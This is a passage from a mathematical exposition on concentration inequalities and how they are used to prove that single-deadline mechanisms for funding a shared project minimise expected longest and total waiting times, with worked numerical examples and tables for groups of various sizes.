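Chebyshev's inequality is the right tool when the variance is all we know. It still works without full independence if the willingness of any two people is uncorrelated, because the variances still add up. It also works for quantities with no upper limit, where Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply.

Hoeffding's inequality suits a proof that the longest wait vanishes as n grows, when p is fixed but its exact value isn't needed. The exponent depends only on n and the gap between p and k/n, so the effect of increasing n is easy to see.

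Chernoff's inequality with relative entropy is better for calculating a numerical bound from the proof, especially when p is near 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues switch to it for their numerical example. Under their bell-curve distribution, p is about 0.84, and the chance that at most 250 of 500 people are willing is below 7.45 × 10⁻⁶⁹. Hoeffding's bound would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵¹. The gap of 17 orders of magnitude has no practical meaning, since the chance that someone has misjudged the distribution is far larger than either bound. The difference between 0.82 and 0.032 in the second column of the table does matter.

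Bernstein's inequality helps when the quantities aren't yes-or-no answers and have a small variance compared with their range. For example, it suits a sum of payments that are nearly always close to their average but could occasionally be large. For yes-or-no answers with a known p, Chernoff's bound already accounts for the variance.

For one group of known size, the exact sum is better than any bound. A computer can calculate it in a fraction of a second, though above about 1,000 people the program should work with logarithms, because the number of ways to choose half the group overflows ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues also provide upper and lower limits simple enough for a pocket calculator. In the first case, the limits are 3.81 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.92 × 10⁻⁶. The upper limit is never more than 89/44, or about 2, times the lower.

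### Why a proof doesn't use the normal curve

The usual classroom method here is the normal approximation. The threshold of 250 is 4.56 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal curve has 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ of its area below that point. Because B takes only whole values, a common correction moves the threshold to 250.5, which gives 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. Both estimates are much closer to the true 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ than any bound in the table except the limits of Zhu and colleagues.

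Both are also too low, so relying on them would understate the risk. In the second case the normal curve gives too high a value, 0.019 with the correction, when the true probability is 0.0098. An approximation may be close, but we can't tell from it alone whether it is too high or too low, or by how much. With a bound we at least know the direction of the error, though the error may be large.

To use the normal curve in a proof, we have to bound its error, which we can do with the Berry–Esseen theorem. For a sum of n independent quantities with the same distribution, the true probability differs from the normal one by at most Cβ/√n at every threshold, where β is the average cubed distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and C is a constant. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, report that C = 0.4690 works for every distribution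 and every n, and that Schulz proved a smaller value, 0.4097, for quantities with only two possible values, such as willing and unwilling.

With p = 0.6, β is about 1.06, so for 500 people the error could be as large as 0.019, about 5,000 times the probability we are trying to estimate. We can therefore prove only that the chance of at most 250 willing people is below about 0.02 with the normal approximation. This bound is tighter than Chebyshev's but over 400 times looser than Hoeffding's, and the group would need some 92 million members for the error term to shrink to e^(−10).

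A better constant won't solve this. The probability that exactly 300 people are willing is 0.036, so the true cumulative probability jumps by that much at 300, while the normal curve rises smoothly. Near the jump, the two must differ somewhere by at least half of it, 0.018. A single error bound for every threshold must therefore be at least 0.018, even though the error far out in the tail is tiny.

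The normal approximation's relative error in the tail grows with the group. When k is half the group, adding people moves the threshold more standard deviations from the mean. The normal curve's exponent is 0.0208 per person, while the true rate is 0.0204, so the gap between the total exponents widens with each new member. The uncorrected normal figure is about ten times too small for 5,000 people and more than a billion times too small for 50,000. The central limit theorem guarantees only that the difference between the two probabilities goes to zero, which it does here because both probabilities approach zero.

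A failure counts n times in the total wait, so the tail bound we use for it must go to zero even after we multiply it by n. With k at half the group, multiplying by n turns Chebyshev's bound of 24/n into 24 at every size, and the Berry–Esseen error into about 10 for 500 people and 97 for 50,000. Hoeffding's bound becomes 0.023 for 500 people and less than 10^-400 for 50,000.

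## Proving that the longest wait vanishes

Guo and colleagues first prove that the expected longest wait under the best single deadline mechanism goes to 0 as the number of people goes to infinity. For each group size, the best mechanism uses the deadline d with the smallest expected longest wait. They show that a deadline fixed in advance does well enough, and since the best deadline can't do worse, they don't need to calculate it.

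### The proof, step by step

1. Fix a deadline d above 0, for example 0.1.
2. Choose a whole number k such that a person accepts a price of 1/k for the time before d with some probability p above 0. Someone with valuation v accepts if d × v is at least 1/k, so p is the probability that v is at least 1/(kd). If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and d is 0.1, any k above 10 works. Taking k = 20 puts the threshold at 0.5, so p is 0.5.
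3. Let B be the number of people out of n who would accept. If B is at least k + 1, everyone gets the free part and nobody waits longer than d. The probability that somebody waits longer than d is therefore at most P(B ≤ k).
4. Apply Hoeffding's inequality. Once n is above k/p, P(B ≤ k) is at most e^(−2n(p − k/n)²). Since k and p stay fixed while n grows, k/n goes to 0, the exponent behaves like −2np², and the probability goes to 0.
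5. Combine the two cases. The longest wait is at most d if B is at least k + 1, and at most 1 otherwise.

The result, as Wang and Guo also write it, is

expected longest wait ≤ d + P(B ≤ k) ≤ d + e^(−2n(p − k/n)²).

With d = 0.1 and k = 20, the exponential is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for 100 people, so their expected longest wait is 0.1 plus a negligible amount.

To get from "at most about d" to 0, we have to choose d first, then k, then the group size. Suppose we want the expected longest wait to be below 0.02. We take d = 0.01, then k = 200, which gives p = 0.5 again, and then a group large enough to push the exponential below 0.01, for which 500 people are plenty. The same procedure works for any positive target, however small, so the limit is 0.

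To make the expected longest wait vanish, the designer has to keep shortening the deadline as the group grows, because any fixed deadline leaves a positive limit. Under M(d) with d fixed, the price in a very large group falls to about 1/n, and the average number of people who still refuse it settles at about f(0)/d, where f(0) is the density of valuations at zero. The expected longest wait then tends to d × (1 − e^(−f(0)/d)). The paper doesn't give this limit, but it follows from the same reasoning as for serial cost sharing. With evenly spread valuations, the limit is 0.632 for d = 1 (plain serial cost sharing) and almost exactly 0.01 for d = 0.01.

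### How much of the density assumption the proof uses

The model assumes a continuous density that is positive everywhere from 0 to 1. The proof uses this only in step 2, to ensure that some k gives a p above 0. It would be enough to assume that a person has some chance of valuing the project above 0. There is then some x above 0 such that she values the project at x or more with positive probability, and every k of at least 1/(dx) gives a p above 0.

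So the theorem doesn't need a density. It holds if half the people value the project at 0 and the other half at 0.8, a distribution Guo and colleagues use in their simulations of small groups. It also doesn't need any valuations to be close to 0 or 1. Continuity does matter for their result that the longest wait under serial cost sharing tends to 1 − e^(−f(0)), because that limit depends on how many people have valuations near zero.

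The weaker condition is enough to prove the limit, but it doesn't determine how large a group must be for the limit to be relevant. Suppose 99 people in 100 don't value the project at all and the hundredth values it at 0.1. The theorem applies, but a group of 500 contains on average five people who value the project. Their combined value is 0.5, and the project costs 1. The group would need to be far larger before the mechanism could pay for the project.

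### The example with 500 people

The example that Guo and colleagues give for the theorem is the one with 500 people, d = 0.01 and k = 250.

When valuations are evenly spread, Chernoff's bound shows that the chance of too few acceptors is at most 3.69 × 10⁻⁵. The expected longest wait is therefore at most 0.0100369, compared with 0.632 under serial cost sharing.

With the bell curve (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1), that chance is below 7.45 × 10⁻⁶⁹, so the bound on the expected longest wait is effectively 0.01.

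The two bounds are almost the same but not equally informative. For evenly spread valuations, 0.01 is close to the best possible bound. Shortening the deadline slightly to 0.0095, with k = 211, gives a failure risk of about 0.0002 by the exact binomial sum and lowers the bound only to 0.0097.

For the bell curve, 0.01 is far from the best possible. Under M(0.01), everyone pays 1/500 and nobody waits if all 500 people have valuations of at least 0.2. This happens in about half of all groups, so the expected longest wait is about 0.005. Plain serial cost sharing lowers this to about 0.000016, because only about one group in 64,000 contains anyone who would refuse to pay 1/500. The best single deadline for 500 people with these valuations is d = 1, with no free part. A short deadline becomes better only at around 200,000 people.

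### How fast the wait shrinks

Guo and colleagues prove that the wait goes to 0 but don't give a rate. A rate follows from their bound if k and d change with the size of the group. The calculation is not in their paper, but it is short for evenly spread valuations.

Set d = c/n for some constant c. The threshold valuation 1/(kd) is then n/(ck), and the gap in Hoeffding's exponent is

p − k/n = 1 − n/(ck) − k/n.

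The two quantities we subtract, n/(ck) and k/n, multiply to 1/c whatever k is. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which makes each of them 1/√c. The best k is therefore about n/√c, the gap is 1 − 2/√c, and

expected longest wait ≤ c/n + e^(−2n(1 − 2/√c)²).

Rounding k to a whole number changes the exponent by an amount of order 1/n. The gap is positive only if c is above 4. For any fixed c above 4, the exponential shrinks much faster than c/n, so the expected longest wait falls in proportion to 1/n.

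In the example with 500 people, d = 0.01 corresponds to c = 5, and the best k is 224 rather than 250. Using 224 lowers Hoeffding's bound on the failure risk from 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which barely changes the total of 0.01.

How close to 4 can c get? It can't be 4 itself, because then the average number of acceptors equals the number needed and the mechanism has no margin. Suppose we let the gap 1 − 2/√c equal √(ln n/n). The exponential is then e^(−2 ln n), or 1/n², and solving for c gives a deadline of

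d = 4/(n(1 − √(ln n/n))²),

which is roughly (4/n) × (1 + 2√(ln n/n)). The extra margin is about a quarter of the deadline for 500 people and under 1% for a million. A margin of a smaller order would not do. If the gap is 1/√n, the exponential is e^(−2), or 0.135, at every group size. Hoeffding's inequality is not to blame for this, since the true chance of at most k acceptors also stays near 0.02, and for a large group that is far more than 4/n.

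The same calculation works for other distributions, with 1/R* in place of 4. R* is the most a fixed price can raise per person on average, the maximum of x(1 − F(x)). For evenly spread valuations this is the maximum of x(1 − x), which is 1/4 at x = 1/2. Let q be the share of people whose valuations reach the best x. With a deadline of d = (1 + s)/(nR*), where s is the margin, and k about nq/(1 + s), the bound becomes

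expected longest wait ≤ (1 + s)/(nR*) + e^(−2n(qs/(1 + s))²).

For the bell curve, R* is about 0.337, at a valuation of about 0.39, so the deadline can shrink like 3/n.

### No permitted mechanism can do much better

Under Myerson's rule, no other mechanism can make the wait shrink faster than 1/n for people with the lowest valuations, because people pay only to shorten their own wait.

With everyone else's report fixed, one person's delay falls from t(0) to t(1) as her report rises from 0 to 1, and we can treat each small drop as a separate sale. If the delay falls by δ at a report of z, the mechanism in effect offers her a slice of time of length δ for zδ. She buys it if her valuation is at least z, which has probability 1 − F(z), so on average the slice brings in δ × z(1 − F(z)), which is at most δ × R*. Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) derives the formula for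 expected payments used here by changing the order of integration in the payment rule. Hartline's *Optimal Mechanisms* (2013) states the same fact in terms of prices. Any mechanism for one person is equivalent to drawing a fixed price at random, so it can't raise more than the best fixed price.

Adding up the slices, her expected payment is at most R* × (t(0) − t(1)), and so at most R* × t(0). The expected payments of all n people have to add up to the probability that the group builds the project, because the payments total 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A person with valuation 0 therefore waits, on average over the other people's valuations, at least

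(1 − failure probability)/(nR*).

For a mechanism that treats people differently, this is a lower bound on the average of their waits at valuation 0. It is enough to consider mechanisms that treat people alike. In the paper that introduced the model, Guo and colleagues pointed out that averaging a mechanism over all orderings of the people makes it treat them alike without changing the expected longest wait or total wait.

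With evenly spread valuations the floor is about 4/n, or 0.008 for 500 people, while under M(d) everyone waits about 0.01 or less. The floor also limits how often a small group can build. Because no wait is longer than 1, the probability of building is at most nR*. In the group where one person in a hundred values the project at 0.1, R* is 0.001, so 500 people can build it at most half the time under any permitted mechanism.

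This is a lower bound on the wait of a person with valuation 0. For 500 people with bell-curve valuations, the bound is about 0.006, but the expected longest wait under serial cost sharing is 0.000016. The expected longest wait can be smaller than the bound because the group almost never includes a person with valuation 0, whom serial cost sharing would make wait for the whole period.

For evenly spread valuations, a further step gives a lower bound on the longest wait. Brown University's notes rewrite the expected payment as the average of φ(v) × (1 − t), where φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) is the "virtual value", the revenue gained by serving a person minus the revenue lost by charging people with higher valuations less. For evenly spread valuations, φ(v) is 2v − 1, which averages 0, so a person's expected payment equals the average of (1 − 2v) × t. The mechanism therefore raises money by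 making people with valuations below 1/2 wait and loses money by making people with valuations above 1/2 wait.

Let L be the longest wait and let S be the sum of 1 − 2v over the people with valuations below 1/2. Nobody's wait exceeds L, so the total expected payment is at most the average of L × S. On average S is n/4. By Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds n/4 + √(n ln n) with probability at most 1/n², and even then L × S is at most n. Hence

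1 − failure probability ≤ (n/4 + √(n ln n)) × E[L] + 1/n.

A failure makes the longest wait 1, so the failure probability is at most E[L], the expected longest wait. Substituting this and rearranging gives

E[L] ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(n/4 + √(n ln n) + 1).

This is about 0.0055 for 500 people, which is weaker than 0.008, but both it and the upper bound for M(d) approach 4/n as the group grows. So with evenly spread valuations, single deadline mechanisms are asymptotically optimal for the longest wait in the demanding sense that the ratio between their longest wait and the shortest one any permitted mechanism can achieve goes to 1. The theorem itself shows only that the wait goes to 0, which would also be true of a mechanism with a wait of 100/n.

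In their first paper on release delays, Guo and colleagues used linear programming to compute numerical lower bounds on the longest wait. With evenly spread valuations, they got 0.46 for five people and 0.29 for ten. They chose a cutoff and multiplied the average wait of a person below it by the probability that the group contains at least one such person. This assumes that the average wait of a person below the cutoff is no longer than the expected longest wait in groups that contain one, which can be false. A randomly chosen person with a low valuation is more likely to be in a group with many such people, where the project is more likely to fall through. The two figures may therefore be somewhat too high. The sum S avoids the problem because it counts everyone with a low valuation, and it hardly varies in a large group.

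### What the tail bound contributes

In the upper bound, the deadline can shrink as the group grows because the cost per person falls. Each person faces a smaller price, so a shorter period of early access is enough to make it worth paying. The tail bound ensures that enough payers turn up for the group to rely on the average, but it doesn't shorten the deadline.

The closed formula for evenly spread valuations shows how little the two overlap. For 500 people it gives:

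| c | Deadline c/n | Hoeffding's bound on too few payers | Bound on expected longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| 4.75 | 0.0095 | 0.0011 | 0.0106 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.000014 | 0.0100 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.012 |

At c = 4.5 the risk of too few payers makes up most of the bound, and raising the deadline by about a ninth removes nearly all of that risk. From c = 5 upwards the bound is just the deadline, so a sharper inequality can't lower it there. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact binomial sum lets the designer reduce c from about 5 to about 4.75. No inequality can take c below 4 in a large group, because that limit comes from the incentive to pay and would hold even if the designer could predict the number of payers perfectly.

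Norman finds the same separation in a model where the cost rises with the group. In a large group, fixed fees work almost as well as the best mechanism because the amount of the good that mechanism provides becomes practically certain, but the fee doesn't fall towards zero. In the model with delays, if the cost doubled whenever the group did, the lower bound of (1 − failure probability)/(nR*) would be constant, and people with low valuations would wait just as long in a group of a million as in a group of a thousand.

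## Proving that the total wait is as short as possible

Because the total wait doesn't vanish, the proof needs a lower bound as well as a good mechanism. Guo and colleagues show that in large groups every permitted mechanism has an expected total wait of at least about r*, and that a single deadline mechanism comes as close to r* as we like. The lower bound rules out a much better mechanism, and the deadline mechanism shows that the bound can be nearly reached.

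### What a unit of money costs in waiting

Suppose we offer one person the project for the whole period at a price x, and she gets nothing if she refuses. She accepts with probability 1 − F(x), so the offer raises x(1 − F(x)) on average. She refuses with probability F(x) and then waits for the whole period, so the offer causes an average wait of F(x). The waiting per unit of money raised is

r(x) = F(x)/(x(1 − F(x))),

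and r* is the smallest value of r(x) over all prices.

When valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(x) is x and r(x) simplifies to 1/(1 − x), which falls toward 1 as the price approaches 0. To raise 1 at a price of 0.5, we need to ask four people on average, and two of them refuse. At a price of 0.01, we need to ask about 101 people, but only about one refuses. So r* is 1, although no price above 0 attains it.

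Low prices do badly when many people hardly care about the project. Guo and colleagues also test Beta(0.5, 0.5), a U-shaped distribution in which most people value the project either very little or a great deal. Its F(x) is (2/π) × arcsin(√x). About 6.4% of people value the project below 0.01, compared with 1% under the even spread, so at a price of 0.01 nearly seven people refuse for every unit raised.

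| Price x | r(x), even spread | r(x), Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 6.81 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.58 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.37 | 1.59 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 2.98 |

For the U-shaped distribution, r* is about 1.927, reached at a price near 0.37. Any price between 0.25 and 0.5 leads to at most 4% more waiting than the best price.

### Why no mechanism gets below r*

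Budget balance makes the floor hard to prove directly. Payments must add up to exactly 1 whenever the group builds, so what one person pays depends on how many others are paying, and we can't study each person separately. Guo and colleagues relax the constraint, requiring only that the average total payment equal the probability of building. Every mechanism that balances the budget for each set of reports also balances it on average, so a floor for all mechanisms that meet the relaxed constraint also holds for those that meet the original one.

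The relaxed constraint involves only averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the problem splits into n one-person problems. Chawla and Miller (2016), in *Mechanism Design for Subadditive Agents via an Ex-Ante Relaxation*, use the same method for a seller with many items and many buyers, and credit it to Alaei (2011). The seller can sell each item only once, but the relaxation requires this only on average. They solve the problem for each buyer, then combine the solutions into a mechanism that respects the original limit.

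For one person, we can reuse the slices of time from the previous section. On average, a slice of length δ offered for zδ raises δ × z(1 − F(z)) and makes her wait δ × F(z). The ratio of waiting to money is r(z), which is at least r*. Any delay she still faces at the highest possible report adds to her wait and raises nothing. Her expected wait is therefore at least r* times her expected payment.

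The link between one-buyer mechanisms and random fixed prices is standard. *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* (Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah, 2016) proves it as a lemma for a result about selling over several periods, and *Stable Mechanisms* (Feng and Liu, 2026) uses it to analyse a monopolist who doesn't know what buyers are willing to pay. Those papers use the link to bound revenue, whereas here it is used to bound the waiting that goes with a given revenue.

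Adding up over all n people, the expected payments come to the probability of building, so

expected total wait ≥ r* × (1 − failure probability).

Guo and colleagues reach this line by first considering only mechanisms that treat people alike, so that each person pays (1 − failure probability)/n on average. This restriction is harmless but unnecessary for the sum, because the inequality holds for each person separately. The published argument is only a paragraph long, and Wang (2022) labels it an outline in the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem*, which contains the same theorem.

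The lower bound on the total wait also applies to mechanisms in which honesty is the best policy only on average, because the argument uses only each person's wait and payment averaged over the other people's valuations. Relaxing strategy-proofness in this way would therefore not shorten the total wait in the limit.

### Why only mechanisms that rarely fail matter

The factor (1 − failure probability) seems to create a loophole, because the floor falls as failure becomes more likely. The floor is r*/2 for a mechanism that fails half the time and 0 for one that never builds.

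But each failure adds n to the total wait, so a mechanism that fails with probability φ has an expected total wait of at least nφ. If some mechanism keeps the total wait below a constant C for every group size, then any mechanism that fails with probability above C/n has a longer expected total wait, and we can ignore it. The best mechanism therefore fails with probability at most C/n, and its floor r*(1 − C/n) tends to r* as n grows.

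Guo and colleagues use a simple mechanism to prove that such a constant exists. The group picks a whole number k above 1 and offers people, one at a time, access for the whole period at a price of 1/k. Once k people have agreed, the group builds the project and gives everyone not yet approached free, immediate access. Anyone who refused gets nothing. If fewer than k agree, nobody pays and the group doesn't build.

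The proof only requires the total wait to stay bounded, but its value is easy to calculate. On average, kF(1/k)/(1 − F(1/k)) people refuse before the k-th person agrees, which equals r(1/k). The chance that fewer than k people agree shrinks exponentially as n grows, so even multiplied by n it adds almost nothing in a large group. With evenly spread valuations, the total wait tends to 2 for k = 2 and to about 1.01 for k = 100. Under the U-shaped distribution, k = 3 gives about 1.933, within 0.3% of r*.

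So if only the total wait matters, this mechanism is useful in its own right. It has two drawbacks. Its price must be 1/k for some whole number k, so it generally can't match the best price exactly. It also puts the whole burden on whoever refuses early, who never gets the project, while someone with the same valuation further down the list gets it free. Under the U-shaped distribution with k = 3, somebody waits for the whole period in about 78% of groups.

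We can also skip the constant C altogether. Any mechanism with failure probability φ has a total wait of at least r*(1 − φ) and of at least nφ. The first of these falls as φ rises and the second grows, and they are equal when φ = r*/(n + r*). Whatever φ is, then,

expected total wait ≥ r* × n/(n + r*).

This bound holds for every permitted mechanism and every group size. For 500 people, it is only 0.2% below r* under the even spread and 0.4% below r* under the U-shaped distribution.

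### A deadline that reaches r*

The one-person problem also suggests which mechanism to look for. If a price x* attains r*, the way to raise money on average with the least waiting is to offer everyone a single slice of time at the rate x*, just long enough for total payments to average 1. The slice has length 1/(n × x*(1 − F(x*))) and price 1/k, where k = n(1 − F(x*)) is the average number of buyers.

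This would balance the budget on average, but in about half of all groups fewer than k people would buy and the money would fall short. Guo and colleagues therefore lengthen the slice by a small proportion ε and run the single deadline mechanism M(d) with

d = (1 + ε)/(n × x*(1 − F(x*))).

A person pays 1/k for the time before this deadline if her valuation is at least 1/(kd), which is x*/(1 + ε). The threshold has dropped slightly below x*, so the people with valuations between x*/(1 + ε) and x* are now willing as well. Call their share of the distribution β. The share of willing people exceeds k/n by exactly β, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

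P(B ≤ k) ≤ e^(−2nβ²),

where B is again the number of people willing to pay 1/k.

If B is k or less, the proof assumes the worst and counts a wait of 1 for all n people. If B is larger, everyone gets the free part and at least k people pay. The other n − k, at most, wait until d, and their waits add up to

(n − k) × d = n F(x*) × (1 + ε)/(n × x*(1 − F(x*))) = (1 + ε) r*.

The group size cancels, because the number of people who wait grows in proportion to n while the deadline shrinks like 1/n. Putting the two cases together,

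expected total wait ≤ (1 + ε) r* + n e^(−2nβ²).

For a fixed ε, the last term goes to 0 as the group grows, so the limit is at most (1 + ε)r*. This holds for every ε above 0, and the best single deadline does at least as well as the deadline for each ε, so its total wait can't settle above r*. The floor means it can't settle below r* either, so it converges to r*.

The number n(1 − F(x*)) is rarely whole, but rounding it up reduces the margin β by at most 1/n, which makes no difference in the limit. Under the even spread, r(x) is smallest at a price of 0, where the formula for d divides by 0, so Guo and colleagues replace x* with a tiny positive price. The limit is then slightly above r*, by an amount that shrinks with the price.

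Chawla and Miller's stitched mechanism guarantees a constant fraction of the best revenue, while here stitching loses nothing in the limit, because a project everyone can share cannot run out of stock. The only thing that can go wrong is a shortage of payers, which becomes very unlikely as the group grows. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (2026) makes the same two-part argument for a designer who divides tasks among workers. It first requires only that every task gets a worker on average, which limits what any permitted mechanism can achieve. It then shows that the solution to this easier problem is approximately optimal for the real one in a large market.

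According to the survey *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018), results of this type usually work because one participant's effect on prices and outcomes becomes negligible as the market grows. That describes M(d) well. In a small group, a person may lose the free part because the others couldn't pay without her. In a large group this almost never happens and the price hardly moves, so she in effect faces a fixed price for the time before d, as in the one-person problem.

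### Why the exponential beats the factor n

Chebyshev's inequality can't control the last term, because the term multiplies the failure probability by n and Chebyshev's bound on that probability shrinks only like 1/n. The product is p(1 − p)/β² at every group size, where p is the share of people who are willing. For the U-shaped distribution with ε = 0.1, β is about 0.022 and the product is about 480. A smaller ε makes this worse, because β shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, so the product grows roughly like 1/ε².

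Hoeffding's bound on the same quantity is about 0.5 for 10,000 people and less than 0.0001 for 20,000. For 500 people the bound is far too loose to be useful, although the mechanism performs well at that size.

The proof works with any bound that falls faster than 1/n, not just an exponential one. Applying Markov's inequality to the fourth power of the distance from the mean, rather than the square, gives a bound of order 1/n². For ε = 0.1, the waits caused by failure are then at most about 690,000/n. This goes to 0, so the theorem would still hold, but the bound is small only for groups of many millions.

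### What the simulations found for 500 people

Guo and colleagues checked the result by simulating 100,000 groups of 500 people for each of three distributions. In the table below, M(1) is plain serial cost sharing.

| Valuations | Mechanism | Measured total wait | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | M(1) | 1.006 | 0.998 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | M(0.01) | 1.935 | 1.920 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | M(1) | 14.48 | 1.920 |
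| Bell curve (mean 0.5, s.d. 0.1) | M(1) | 0.00023 | 0.000015 |

The floor depends on how often the best mechanism fails, which is unknown because the best mechanism is unknown. The paper derives a limit from the measured total wait of M(1), which the best mechanism's total wait can't exceed. Under the even spread, M(1)'s total wait is 1.006. A failure adds 500 to the total, so the best mechanism fails with probability at most 1.006/500, or about 0.002, and the floor is 1 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.998. For the U-shaped distribution, the limit is 1.935/500, or 0.00387, and the floor is 1.927 × (1 − 0.00387) = 1.920. The formula r* × n/(n + r*) gives the same two floors without a simulation.

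These inferred probabilities are very cautious upper limits. Under the even spread, serial cost sharing with 500 people practically never fails, and nearly all of its total wait comes from the people it excludes.

Much of the small gap in the first row is sampling noise. In a group of 500, on average one person has a valuation below 1/500. Removing her raises the price slightly for the rest, which pushes out another 0.002 people, so the true total wait is about 1.002. The number turned away varies by about 1 from group to group, so an average over 100,000 groups is typically off by about 0.003, and a measurement of 1.006 is consistent with the true value.

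In the U-shaped case, serial cost sharing causes more than seven times as much waiting as M(0.01). At a price of about 1/500, more than 14 people refuse to pay and never get the project. Under M(0.01), about 306 people pay roughly 0.0033 each and the remaining 194 wait 0.01 each, for a total wait of 1.935. Serial cost sharing does worse as the group grows, because the number of people who value the project at less than 1/n is about 0.64 × √n under this distribution, or about 640 in a group of a million.

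That deadline is about 8% longer than the shortest one that covers the cost on average at the best price, so the proof's formula allows a total wait of up to 1.08 × 1.927, or about 2.08. The actual total is lower because the longer deadline attracts more payers than the proof counts. In a large group, the total wait under M(d) is close to r(x) at the threshold valuation x where the mechanism settles. Here that threshold is about 0.33 instead of 0.37, but r(x) is flat around its minimum, so the shift adds very little to the total wait.

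Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this distribution. Guo and colleagues assume a density without infinitely steep stretches, and the density of Beta(0.5, 0.5) is infinite at 0 and 1. The proof still works, because it requires only a price that attains r*, or prices that come arbitrarily close, and some people with valuations just below that price. The U-shaped distribution meets both conditions.

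The paper describes the bell-curve result as obviously close to optimal. In absolute terms it is, since 0.00023 means that serial cost sharing turned away 23 people in 100,000 groups. But that is about 15 times the floor and far more than the model predicts. If the bell curve is cut off at 0 and 1, we should expect between one and two people in 100,000 groups. The most likely explanation is that the simulation moved draws below 0 up to 0 instead of discarding them, which would turn away about 16. Neither version contradicts the theorem, but the figure shouldn't be used to measure how close M(1) comes to the floor.

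### The total stays, but each person's share shrinks

The average wait per person is about r*/n, which goes to 0 as the group grows, but the total wait stays near r*. That total is above 0 whenever some people have valuations arbitrarily close to 0. If, for example, everyone valued the project at 0.2 or more, any group of five or more could charge equal shares without anyone refusing, and the total wait would be exactly 0. In the formula, F(0.2) and r* would then both be 0.

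Some people can wait a long time even when the average wait is small. Under the even spread, serial cost sharing has the best possible total wait in the limit, but it shuts out one person on average for the whole period, and its expected longest wait is 0.632. A deadline of 0.01 is better for the longest wait, but it raises the total wait for 500 people to about 1.38, because only people with valuations above about 0.28 find the price for that short stretch worth paying. A designer with 500 people therefore has to choose between reducing the total wait and reducing the longest one.

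The conflict fades in larger groups. A deadline of 1/√n shrinks more slowly than the 4/n the payments require. For 10,000 people with evenly spread valuations, the deadline is again 0.01, but now almost everybody pays. About 101 people wait until the deadline, so the total wait is 1.01.

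## Judging whether the claim says anything about a group of a given size

Both limit theorems could be true of a useless mechanism. Suppose a coordinator never builds anything for a group of fewer than ten billion people and uses the best single deadline for larger groups. The expected longest wait still tends to 0 and the expected total wait to r*, but everybody in every group that could exist today waits for the whole period. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, gives a similar example from statistics, an estimator that equals 42 for any sample smaller than ten billion. He quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who called limit theorems "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

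The proofs also contain a bound for finite groups, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every group size. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) contrasts concentration estimates of this kind with limit theorems, which become reliable only as the number of variables grows without bound. If we stop the proof just before n goes to infinity, we have an inequality that a designer can apply to 10 people as well as to 10,000.

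1. Put the actual n into the inequality and search for the d and k that make it smallest. This is the guarantee.
2. Calculate the mechanism's true expected wait, or simulate it.
3. Find a floor, meaning a wait that no permitted mechanism can beat at this n.
4. Compare the three numbers.

If the guarantee is close to the floor, the designer can skip the simulation, because the true wait lies between them. If the guarantee is high but the simulated wait is near the floor, the mechanism is good and only the proof is loose. A simulated wait far above the floor is harder to interpret, since either a better mechanism exists or the floor is too low.

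Simulation works equally well for small and large groups because, as Geyer points out, its error depends on how long the computer runs and not on the sample size. The longest wait is between 0 and 1, so an average over 100,000 simulated groups has a standard error of at most 0.0016. But a simulation can miss rare failures, each of which adds n to the total wait. A tail bound covers these missed cases. In the running example with 500 people, only about one group in 260,000 has too few willing payers, so about two in three simulations of 100,000 groups would contain no such case.

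### The longest wait for ten people and for a thousand

The table gives the three numbers for the longest wait when valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The guarantee is the smallest value of c/n + e^(−2n(1 − 2/√c)²) over c, and the deadline is the c/n that attains it. The true wait is for serial cost sharing, which has an exact formula and is the obvious alternative to a short deadline. The floor is the lower bound that the virtual-value argument gives for every permitted mechanism.

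| People | Best deadline in the formula | Guarantee | Serial cost sharing, exact | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.651 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.642 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.636 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.634 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 | 0.632 | 0.0055 |
| 1,000 | 0.0046 | 0.0047 | 0.632 | 0.0030 |

For ten people the guarantee is almost useless. It bounds the longest wait at 0.98, or 0.99 once k is rounded to a whole number, while a group that never builds anything has a longest wait of 1. Much of the looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and using the exact binomial sum instead lowers the bound to 0.79. The proof also adds d and the failure risk P as if both could happen at once. Replacing that sum with P + d(1 − P), as Guo and colleagues do in an intermediate step, lowers the bound further to 0.67. This is still above the 0.651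 of serial cost sharing, so for ten people the argument can't show that any short deadline is better than no deadline.

From 15 people on, the guarantee for the best deadline is below the exact longest wait under serial cost sharing, which proves that a deadline helps. At 500 people the guarantee is 0.0099, almost equal to the true value. Well over a hundred people decline to pay, so in practically every group the longest wait is the deadline itself, 0.0098. The guarantee is also less than twice the floor.

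These numbers don't carry over to other distributions. With the bell-curve valuations from the earlier example, a guarantee of about 0.01 for a short deadline would mislead a designer who skipped step 2, because plain serial cost sharing does far better.

### A true theorem with an empty bound

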